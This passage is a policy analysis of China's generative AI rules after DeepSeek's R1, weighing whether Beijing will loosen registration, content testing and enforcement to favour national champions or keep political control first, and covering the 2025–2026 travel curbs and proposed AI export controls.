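# Will Beijing loosen AI regulation to back its leading AI companies after DeepSeek?

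## China's rules for generative AI and the events of early 2025

Since August 2023, China has regulated generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must test it for forbidden content, much of it political, and register it with the state. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with ties to a hedge fund, released a model called R1 that came close to the best American systems, and within a month China's leaders had met its founder twice. Analysts have disagreed ever since about how this success would affect the rules. Some expected Beijing to relax them so that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other leading model makers could become national champions, companies that a state favours and protects because their success serves its aims. Others expected Beijing to put political control of content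 first, even if that did the companies some harm.

### The meetings of January and February 2025

According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng had the company release its R1 model around noon on 20 January 2025, then left for the leadership compound in Beijing, where Premier Li Qiang was gathering opinions on the government's annual work report. Liang was the only guest from a company that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* noted that week that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. It described the invitation as political recognition with both benefits and risks. A national champion finds investors and government contracts more easily, but it may also face new scrutiny and demands such as "golden shares", small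 state holdings that carry special rights over a company.

Four weeks later, on 17 February, Xi Jinping held a symposium for private business. Six executives spoke, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Wang Chuanfu of the car maker BYD, Lei Jun of Xiaomi and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree. Liang did not speak, but CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, described footage showing him in the room with Pony Ma of Tencent and Jack Ma of Alibaba.

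Xi told the entrepreneurs that this was a prime time for them to use their abilities and promised equal access to markets and finance, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). In a longer official account, translated in Sinocism's *Xi Jinping emphasized at the private enterprise symposium* (2025), he said that the Party's basic policy on the private sector "cannot and will not change" and ordered officials to curb arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures. He added that no company, whatever its ownership, could escape punishment for breaking the law. That account does not mention AI or online content.

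Observers paid most attention to Jack Ma. In 2020 he had criticized China's financial regulators in a public speech, and days later the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. The campaign against technology firms that followed lasted into 2022 and included a $2.8 billion antitrust fine for Alibaba and an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi. Ma was rarely seen in public after that, so his seat in Xi's audience seemed to show that he was back in favor. *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025) reported that observers saw the event as a "symbolic" end to the crackdown.

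Others were more careful. Bloomberg's *Xi hosts summit with Jack Ma, Chinese private sector leaders* (2025) quotes You Chuanman, a legal scholar in Singapore, as saying that the meeting marked an "enabling policy" but not a complete reversal. Bloomberg added that few China watchers expected a return to the looser treatment of the years before 2020. Firstpost pointed out that Xi had reassured entrepreneurs at a similar gathering in 2018, two years before the crackdown began.

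### The regulators and the Interim Measures

China has no comprehensive AI law. The main rules for chatbots are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Three bodies matter most to how these rules work.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, controls online content, drafted the Interim Measures and leads their enforcement. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promotes growth. It is listed second, after the CAC, among the seven agencies that issued the Measures. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, consider this significant because the order of signatures is one measure of an agency's influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. The final text was also milder than the draft that the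 CAC had published on its own that April. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, turns the general duties in the Measures into quantitative tests. Companies help write them, and the drafters of the current standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud.

The Measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether through an app, a website or a programming interface. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep their services from producing banned content, which includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, harm to the nation's image, obscenity and false information. They must also use lawfully obtained training data, prevent discrimination, protect users' personal information and label generated images and video. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for a chatbot's output as the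 producer of that content, so a company cannot defend itself by arguing that a user asked for the offending text.

Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can train a model that discusses any subject, and a manufacturer can run one on its own production data, without registering either model. The boundary is less clear for products sold to businesses. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise's 2024 study of registration in practice, cites Chinese lawyers who said that officials read "public" rather broadly and may include some of these products.

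Regulators punish violations of the Measures under existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

Under Article 3, the state places equal emphasis on "development" and "security", a formula Chinese officials use to describe the whole policy. Development covers economic growth and technical progress. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and in AI regulation it covers risks from leaked personal data to incitement against the state. Officials can cite the article to support either lighter rules or new restrictions. Those who want lighter rules can also quote a saying common in Party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which the legal scholar Zhang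 Linghan used as the title of her analysis of the 2023 rules. Even frequent use of the formula in speeches is therefore poor evidence of a change in either direction.

### How a chatbot gets registered

Registration is compulsory for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define the phrase, but regulators apply it to almost every chatbot open to the public.

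The start-up must first check its training data against TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the national standard that followed it, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Before collecting text from a website or a data vendor, it checks a sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the start-up cannot use any of that source. It checks again after collection, then filters the remaining text with keywords, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human reviewers. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly.

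TC260's 2024 document requires a start-up that builds on another company's model to choose one already on file with the regulator. Once a leading model is registered, many smaller products can therefore be built on it.

Next the start-up writes an examination for its own chatbot. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of core socialist values, such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography
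- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breach of privacy
- two failures of accuracy or reliability that matter in sensitive fields like medicine

The start-up needs at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups. It also needs a smaller set of questions that the chatbot must refuse and another of questions that it must answer. The pass marks are the same in the 2024 document and the 2025 standard.

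| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of banned content |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98% free of banned content |
| Answers to questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% free of every listed risk |
| Questions the chatbot must refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
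| Questions the chatbot must answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

The test in the last row prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing every sensitive question. Such a chatbot would do well on the two tests above it, since a refusal contains no banned content. But the set of questions it must answer has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and its answers must still avoid the listed risks.

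A start-up may assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assesses itself, the 2024 document requires signatures from its legal representative and from the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment. The 2025 standard is formally only "recommended", but the newsletter AI Safety in China explains that companies cannot avoid it in practice because they must submit their keyword lists and test questions when they register.

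The next step is the filing itself, which has two tracks. The first is an online algorithm filing that dates from 2022 rules for recommendation systems, and lawyers describe it as largely a formality. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) dates DeepSeek's first entry to June 2024, seven months before R1. The second track applies to large models and is much harder. Our start-up sends its self-assessment, user agreement, data-labelling rules, keyword list and test questions to the Sichuan office of the CAC, and opens test accounts so that officials can question the chatbot before launch. If they dislike the answers, the start-up adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. The national CAC publishes the names of the services that pass.

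Much of this second track has no explicit basis in the published rules. Bit Wise's lawyers agreed that political and other content controls come first, but disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the papers to Beijing. Nobody outside the process knows which questions officials ask.

Scholars disagree over whether this is registration or licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many firms merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has argued that regulators made it a licensing system by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts and the later study by Pi and colleagues support Sheehan's reading. A company never formally fails, but it can stay in the cycle of corrections for a long time. Some companies waited months in the first period, Sheehan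 (2026) recalls in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Launching without registration can bring a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges. The city of Shenzhen rewards registration with subsidies of up to one million yuan per algorithm.

After launch, the start-up must monitor what users type, employ enough staff to watch over the service, and suspend users who keep entering banned material. The 2024 document set the limit at three banned entries in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the provider set its own. When the chatbot produces illegal content, the start-up must stop it, retrain the model and report the case to the authorities. It must also refresh its test questions every month, repeat its safety assessment after each important update, and report changes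 to its filing within ten working days.

Pi and colleagues doubt that officials have the capacity to fully check such detailed submissions. The Georgetown University editors of the standard's English translation question whether its stricter demands can be enforced in an industry that releases new models so quickly.

### Three meanings of loosening

Predictions that Beijing would "loosen" its rules have mixed up three different changes, and each needs its own evidence.

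Beijing could soften its written rules by amending the Interim Measures, lowering pass marks, shortening the list of risks, or adding exemptions, for instance for models that anyone can download. A permissive national AI Law would also count as loosening. New binding duties or higher thresholds would count against it. These changes are the easiest to check, because the government publishes its rules.

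The CAC could also enforce its rules less strictly without changing them. Signs of this would be shorter waits for approval, fewer rounds of correction, a simpler procedure for low-risk services, and fewer takedowns and campaigns against offenders. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was considering full checks for high-risk models only, since it could not keep up with the filings. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs. Lighter enforcement is harder to confirm, because the CAC publishes successful filings but not rejections, so a rise in approvals may only reflect a rise in applicants. Approvals may also come faster because companies have become better at filtering, even if the regulator is as strict as before. And the CAC might be more lenient only with the national champions, not with small start-ups.

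The best test of whether Beijing has loosened its limits on political content is to put the same sensitive questions to successive Chinese models and compare the answers. A drop in refusals is weak evidence, since the standard already penalises a chatbot that refuses too much. The limits have loosened only if chatbots give answers they previously could not, such as criticism of Party leaders or an account of the 1989 Tiananmen killings that departs from the official one.

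Xi's promises of February 2025 relate at most to the second of these changes. Fewer arbitrary fines and inspections would help technology companies, including DeepSeek, but the symposium did not change the tests that chatbots must pass.

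## The case that Beijing will loosen its rules

Analysts who expect Beijing to relax its AI rules point out that it has done so before. In April 2023 the CAC proposed rules for generative AI that no chatbot could have met. Companies and scholars objected, and in July the government issued a milder version that the NDRC co-signed. Chinese firms were well behind OpenAI at the time and the economy was weak, so leaders gave up some control to help the firms catch up. These analysts argue that if Beijing did that for companies that were behind, it should do at least as much for DeepSeek and Alibaba now that they can compete.

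### The softening of the 2023 draft

The April 2023 draft of the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) required providers to ensure that their training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, and that everything their chatbots generated was "true and accurate". No company could guarantee accurate output, because language models sometimes generate falsehoods. Matt Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called the requirement "a potentially insurmountable hurdle".

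The CAC took comments on the draft until 10 May. Sun and Zeng note in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that industry participants and legal experts also made their views public. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment describe roundtables and articles in which Chinese scholars proposed changes to particular clauses. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot Ernie Bot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The July text included many of these changes.

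| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as public services | Public services only |
| Accuracy of answers | Answers must be true and accurate | Provider takes "effective measures" to improve accuracy |
| Quality of training data | Provider ensures truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes "effective measures" to improve them |
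| Security assessment | All public services | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people |
| Banned output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months | Provider must correct the model, with no deadline |
| Misbehaving users | Provider suspends or ends service, even for breaches of business ethics | Provider can start with a warning, and only illegal acts count |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No explicit ban |
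| Fines set by the Measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The change that probably mattered most to companies was that they had to make an effort rather than guarantee a result. A provider whose chatbot gave a wrong answer would have automatically broken the April rules, but under the July rules it can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable steps. The final text also promised shared computing resources and public training data. A few changes were stricter, requiring providers to report illegal content, and users who broke the law, to the authorities.

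TC260 also loosened its safety requirements as it drafted them. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* notes that an early version would have made companies keep a blacklist of data sources, but later drafts dropped this requirement. Companies must still reject any source that fails the sampling test for banned content.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) counts only two substantive concessions by Beijing, the end of blanket licensing and the removal of the truth requirement. But Beijing also dropped the three-month deadline, the fines and the ban on profiling, all of which would have cost companies money. Abiri is right, though, that the content rules stayed strict.

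### Leniency as a strategy

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, offers the fullest explanation of why Beijing would be deliberately lenient. She argues that the Interim Measures mostly restate existing law, give the public little new protection, and are mainly valuable as a signal. Chinese regulators and judges answer to the leadership and watch for signs of what it wants. A text agreed on by seven agencies is a more credible sign than a speech because the agencies had to reconcile their conflicting aims first. In her reading, the July text showed investors and officials that those who favored AI development had become more influential than those who favored strict control.

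She points out that the state not only regulates AI but also invests in it, supplies data and is a major customer, so strict rules would hurt its own projects. American limits on chip exports make it even more reluctant to hold its companies back. Job losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy have not yet become serious threats to social stability. And after the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese technology companies, leaders needed to win back investors. AI can also strengthen political control, so strong AI companies are useful to the security side of the state too. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes how the Party uses language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads.

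Zhang finds the same pattern outside AI. A 2017 draft of China's e-commerce law had eight detailed provisions on data protection, and legislators removed most of them after technology companies lobbied. In September 2023, after companies complained, the CAC proposed exempting most business transfers of data abroad from security assessments. She thinks courts have also followed the leadership's line. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright in an image made with the AI program Stable Diffusion, and the presiding judge said this would encourage people to use AI.

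Zhang Linghan took her title from a saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The saying gives officials a security argument for development, though they usually cite security as a reason to restrict technology. If falling behind the United States is itself a danger, a rule that slows Chinese companies harms security, and an official can argue for removing it without seeming careless. But the saying doesn't specify how much control to give up, and an official who fears unrest more than American competition can accept it and still keep every political test.

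The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarizes Angela Zhang's view that Chinese regulation moves through three phases: a relaxed one in which companies grow, a sudden crackdown, and another relaxed one. Alibaba and Tencent grew freely until 2020 and then faced antitrust penalties. She adds that the Measures are a weaker signal because they are only interim. Her argument explains why Beijing was lenient while its AI companies were young, but it is no reason to expect the leniency to last once DeepSeek is large.

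### The economic motive after DeepSeek

Beijing had an economic reason to soften the rules in 2023. Growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. In the first quarter of 2025, just as R1 was drawing worldwide attention, venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost 50 percent from a year earlier. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment attribute the fall to slow growth, geopolitical uncertainty and regulatory scrutiny. Beijing has the most direct control over regulatory scrutiny.

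State-owned companies and local governments filled part of the gap under AI Plus, the state campaign to spread AI through the economy. The Carnegie researchers describe it as more a rallying cry than a detailed plan. Doctors have used DeepSeek to help draw up treatment plans, hotel groups for customer service, and officials to help search for missing people. Liaoning, a northeastern industrial province, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Provincial leaders compete this way to attract investment and show Beijing they are competent, even though many local governments are deep in debt. Free models like DeepSeek's make the competition affordable because a province can adapt one without paying to train its own.

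All these officials have a stake in light regulation, and the NDRC has a procedure it can use to argue for it. It has promoted reviews that require agencies to assess how new regulations would affect the economy, including business confidence, before issuing them.

AI Plus, however, does not need looser rules on political content. A hospital or factory that uses DeepSeek internally falls outside the Interim Measures, and a hotel that offers guests a chatbot can build it on a model that has already passed the tests. Economic weakness is therefore a good reason to expect faster approvals and less paperwork, but a much weaker reason to expect Beijing to let chatbots say more. The parallel with 2023 is also incomplete. China's leaders feared then that their companies were falling behind. DeepSeek has made them more confident, and the Carnegie researchers find that confident leaders have tended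 to tighten control.

### Why chatbots may worry censors less

The Carnegie Endowment researchers also suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media. A post on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, can reach millions of people within hours, and its readers know that others have seen it too. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, so if it gives one person a forbidden account of Taiwan or Tiananmen, other people normally don't see it. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation for the slight easing in the two years before 2025, not as an announced policy.

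TC260's tests allow occasional failures, since a chatbot passes if 90 percent of its sampled answers are free of the listed risks. That is consistent with the idea that Beijing will loosen its rules, but TC260 may have chosen the figure only because companies could not reliably do better.

The argument has gaps. Users can make a chatbot's private mistakes public by posting screenshots. A popular model may also give millions of people much the same answer to the same question, which could over time shape opinion as much as a single viral post. But if the CAC were convinced that chatbots posed little danger, it could stop treating nearly all of them as services able to sway public opinion, which would exempt them from the security assessment.

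A simpler explanation for the easing is that companies became better at censorship, so regulators came to trust their filters and approved services more quickly. CAC teams have audited companies, focusing heavily on how their models answer politically sensitive questions. The Carnegie researchers link the agency's growing confidence to a rise in approvals from 64 services in 2023 to 238 in 2024. The Measures applied for only four and a half months of 2023, however, so the monthly rate rose only from about 14 to about 20.

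### A filing or a licence?

Angela Zhang argues that officials eased China's initial licensing requirement to mere registration for many firms from late 2023. She bases this on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong that December. She also notes that the first approvals came quickly, with 11 companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, receiving permission within about two weeks of the Measures taking effect. How lenient the system already is depends partly on what registration means in practice.

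Matt Sheehan described a change in the opposite direction in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Chinese authorities have long kept registries of things as varied as construction projects and car colors, and most require only basic information. The algorithm registry began similarly. After chatbots arrived, regulators turned it into something closer to a licence, at first through informal exchanges with companies and later also with TC260's numerical tests.

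The best evidence for choosing between Zhang's and Sheehan's accounts comes from Bit Wise, who interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, some months after Zhang's sources spoke. The lawyers, who had personally guided AI companies through the process, called the algorithm filing a formality and said the official tests of public chatbots were much harder. Zhang's sources may have been describing the filing, or products that needed only that filing. Sheehan's description better fits a public chatbot like DeepSeek's.

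Registration figures also support this case, though less clearly. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that only about 45 percent of the country's 305 large models had registered. Academic institutions had built 60 of them and may never have applied, but excluding those still leaves more than 100 unregistered models. Some were probably for internal use, and others may have been waiting for approval.

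Zhang could still be right about the trend. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said the CAC was considering limiting full checks to high-risk models. The CAC had already relaxed its reviews of data exports that spring, partly because it could not keep up with the applications. Registration is still required, however. In March 2026 Wuxi's internet regulator summoned a company that had launched an AI application without registering it, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026).

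### Leniency and political content

When the Chinese central government removed deadlines and fines in 2023, it left the political restrictions at least as broad as before, so the precedent doesn't suggest that leniency towards industry extends to politics. The April draft banned subversion, separatism and attacks on the socialist system. The final text kept those bans and added bans on content that endangers national security and interests or harms the nation's image. The government also replaced a vague ban on anything that "may upset economic order or social order" with one on undermining social stability.

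The authorities behaved similarly before the crackdown, when Beijing was investing heavily in AI and barely regulating it. In April 2018, they had the news app Toutiao temporarily removed from app stores for inappropriate content. Its owner, ByteDance, blamed algorithms that recommended videos based on popularity and users' preferences, and officials made the company add human oversight to bring its content into line with socialist values.

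Angela Zhang does not dispute this. She describes strict control of information alongside rules that favor industry. *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope*, an analysis from the American think tank CEPA, similarly argues that enforcement is lax but that the state steps in when a company or its product challenges the Party's control. The case for loosening is therefore strongest as a prediction about business regulation.

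Some writers have made broader claims since DeepSeek's success. Abiri wrote in 2025 that Party leaders present AI as a contest for national survival and then "pare back any restraint that might slow deployment". But Abiri's main evidence is the softening of 2023, and Abiri acknowledges that outsiders must infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and successive drafts. The Carnegie researchers, also writing in 2025, were more cautious. They thought a weak economy might restrain Beijing's impulse to control, but expected more restrictions if growth recovered. In early 2026, The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reported that Beijing wanted its companies to lead the world in AI while following an increasingly complex set of rules.

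## The case that political control stays first

Analysts who expect Beijing to keep putting political control first see the softening of 2023 as one phase of a cycle. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in July 2025 that China's leaders loosen their hold on AI companies when they think China is behind in technology and the economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. If so, DeepSeek's success would be a reason to expect more control. Sheehan also argued in 2026 that strict rules did not stop Chinese companies from catching up, so leaders have little reason to drop those rules.

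### Four eras of AI policy

Singer and Sheehan call the years from 2017 to early 2020 the Go-Go Era. The government published a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030 and regulated very little. The economy was growing by about 6.5 percent a year, and China's share of worldwide investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy, while the CAC had a marginal role.

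The Crackdown Era lasted from 2020 to late 2022. Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed China had largely caught up with the United States. Economic growth fell to 2.3 percent in 2020 but rebounded to 8.4 percent in 2021, so leaders thought the economy was strong enough for them to punish technology companies. The CAC became the main AI regulator and wrote binding rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

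ChatGPT, released in November 2022, showed how far Chinese companies had fallen behind. China's economy grew only 3.1 percent that year, large property developers were in trouble, and people protested in the streets against the pandemic lockdowns. During the Catch-Up Era, which lasted until early 2025, the government softened the Interim Measures, put off the AI Law and gave the NDRC more influence. Singer and Sheehan call the period since DeepSeek released R1 the Crossroads Era.

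| Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Predicted policy | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | Weak | Looser | Late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Strong | Strong | Tighter | 2020 to late 2022 |
| Strong | Weak | Unclear | Since early 2025 |
| Behind | Strong | None given; policy was loose | 2017 to early 2020 |

According to Singer and Sheehan, leaders' technological confidence and China's economic growth rose and fell together until 2025, which made it fairly easy to choose between tightening and loosening control of AI. DeepSeek's R1 then restored leaders' confidence in Chinese AI, which gave them a reason to tighten control, while the economy stayed weak, which gave them a reason to loosen it.

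The two researchers saw early signs of tighter control in the treatment of DeepSeek and in new labelling rules. They did not predict a crackdown, but they expected further restrictions if the economy improved. Geopolitical tension or unrest at home could also change the balance. The researchers did not say how much growth would lead leaders to tighten the rules.

### How well the cycle fits

The model is based on three completed eras and only two changes of direction. With so few cases, many other things that changed around 2020 and 2022 would explain the policy equally well.

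The Go-Go Era is the hardest period to explain by economic growth and leaders' view of Chinese technology. The economy was strong and leaders thought China was behind, so the two variables arguably pointed in opposite directions well before 2025. Policy was loose, which may mean that leaders' view of the technology matters more than growth. If so, DeepSeek's success should bring tighter control even in a weak economy. But regulation may have been light simply because the technology was new and officials had not yet worked out how to regulate it.

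Growth figures don't match the other eras closely either. The crackdown started in 2020, when growth was weak, and continued through most of 2022, when growth was low again. By Singer and Sheehan's figures, growth recovered to 5.4 percent in 2023, yet the Catch-Up Era went on for more than a year. They can point to other weaknesses at the time, such as local government debt and falling foreign investment. But their model is hard to prove wrong if they can choose the economic indicator afterwards. Agencies also don't change course all at once. The CAC published its very strict draft of the Interim Measures five months after ChatGPT appeared, when policy was loosening according to the model.

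Leadership politics could explain the crackdown without any cycle. It coincided with Xi's "Common Prosperity" campaign against inequality, the strict pandemic controls and the Party's hundredth anniversary in 2021. In *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies* (2026), an episode of the podcast Differentiated Understanding, Sheehan said that Xi simply decided policy in some areas, and that this happened often between 2020 and 2022. He thinks AI policy works differently, with scholars, officials and companies settling the details within broad limits that the leadership sets. Even so, another campaign by Xi could bring a crackdown whatever the state of the economy.

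In that interview, Sheehan also described 2023 to April 2026 as one era, in which the government had rebalanced towards development, though with many small movements back and forth. His description leaves out the break at DeepSeek's success that was central to the 2025 model.

A weak economy can also produce demands for more control. Sheehan regularly asks Chinese and American experts to rank the risks of AI, and in early 2024 the Chinese group put job losses sixth out of seven. About a year later, some of the same people were much more worried about them. Two of his Chinese contacts traced the change to events in Wuhan, where a taxi company published an open letter against driverless cars and, days later, one of Baidu's robotaxis hit a pedestrian. The online reaction made a lasting impression on officials. Even the NDRC, normally the advocate for growth, is reportedly concerned about AI's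 effect on employment.

China's official growth rate was 5.0 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and the government set a target of 4.5 to 5 percent for 2026. The economy did not clearly recover, so leaders had no new economic reason to tighten control. They still tightened their control over AI companies' staff and technology.

### Control over DeepSeek's staff and investors

Once a company becomes a national champion, the state has more to lose if its researchers, technology or ownership go abroad. Most of what is known about the resulting controls comes from anonymous sources.

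Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's executives had restricted foreign travel by some of its AI researchers. Other sources in the article said that the provincial government of Zhejiang, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, was screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reported that employees who worked on the models also had to hand in their passports, though it was unclear whether the company or the authorities required this. Singer and Sheehan cite further reports that Zhejiang officials told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek, and that leading AI researchers had been told to avoid the United States.

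The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that the travel restrictions had reached other private companies by May 2026. Employers asked engineers to hand in their passports because their work might involve state or commercial secrets. Some employers presented this as company policy and others as government guidance.

In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips abroad. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, links official fears of losing talent to the sale of the Chinese AI company Manus to Meta for $2 billion. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. 吳 (2026) points out in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* that China already restricted foreign travel by nuclear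 scientists, important university researchers and heads of state-owned companies. Similar restrictions now applied to private companies and their employees' families.

The government has confirmed less than this. Rules in force since 15 September 2026 allow exit bans on people who officials believe endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The state-run China Daily, quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), described them as suspected violators of export control or technology trade rules. The reported travel approvals go further because they affect researchers and relatives not accused of anything.

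The state has also invested in DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) lists the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund among the company's backers, along with Tencent and the battery maker CATL. State money can be a burden for a start-up. Sheehan has heard from entrepreneurs who avoid it partly because they fear going to prison if they lose it.

DeepSeek's status has apparently not protected it from the CAC either. InternetUA also mentions a September report that the regulator was investigating DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot AI on suspicion of passing users' requests to Claude, an American model.

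These measures support the view that Beijing tightens control over AI companies as they succeed, but almost all of them concern secrets, staff and ownership. Beijing could keep every DeepSeek researcher in the country and still relax the limits on what the company's chatbot can say about politics.

### The export controls of October 2026

The government took its most far-reaching official step on 16 October 2026, when China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed in Notice No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*) to add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The 23 technologies include large models, computing clusters and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The ministry took comments until 15 November.

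One part of the notice took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad or license it for use there. They must also register if the owner of the technology comes under foreign control, which would give officials advance notice of a sale like Manus's.

According to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, the proposal would restrict any model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. It would also restrict models of any size trained on data that the state classes as "important". *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the account's post. *China moves to curb tech exports, including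 AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, already exceed the parameter limit.

The exemptions are broad. A ministry spokesperson set most of them out for two Xinhua reporters, 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

| What a company wants to do | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Share technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers | No controls |
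| Offer a restricted model abroad through an app, website or programming interface | No controls |
| Release restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Run a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Install a restricted model locally abroad in other cases | Ordinary licence |
| Export a model trained on the state's "core data" | Banned |

R1 is outside the controls because DeepSeek has already published it. A new open model above the limits would need a licence before release. The ministry promises to grant these licences almost as soon as companies apply, but officials would still learn of each release beforehand, and a later government could make approval harder.

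Officials had considered much stricter options. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported over the summer that these ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The talks included Alibaba, ByteDance and the NDRC. In July, Xi repeated his support for open-source AI while calling for new laws and risk monitoring, according to Trivium China (2026). Free Chinese models have become popular abroad, and Trivium expects Beijing to use that advantage for as long as it can.

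National champions seem to have had little trouble with the new procedure. Six days after the announcement, the CCTV-linked account wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another model maker, had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately answered questions.

Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry called the revision routine and not directed at any country. The ministry also cited a security risk, that attackers could use AI to write malicious code. American progress had made this danger more visible. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

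In 2026, China's leaders added restrictions even though they had reason to feel less secure about Chinese technology. This fits poorly with the 2025 model, in which leaders tighten control when they feel strong. Fear of losing technology or of foreign attacks may lead them to tighten control however confident they are. The export rules would also not change the Interim Measures' tests for political content.

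### Catching up under strict rules

In June 2026, Sheehan argued that regulation and competition are compatible. He was writing for Americans after President Trump delayed an order on AI testing to avoid endangering the American lead over China. Sheehan wrote that China had largely caught up during four years under the world's most extensive and burdensome AI rules. If he is right, Beijing can support its leading AI companies without giving up political control.

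He gives part of the credit to a style of rule-making that Chinese officials call *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible":

- **Small** means that each regulation deals with one problem, such as deepfakes or chatbots, where the European Union passed a single comprehensive AI law.
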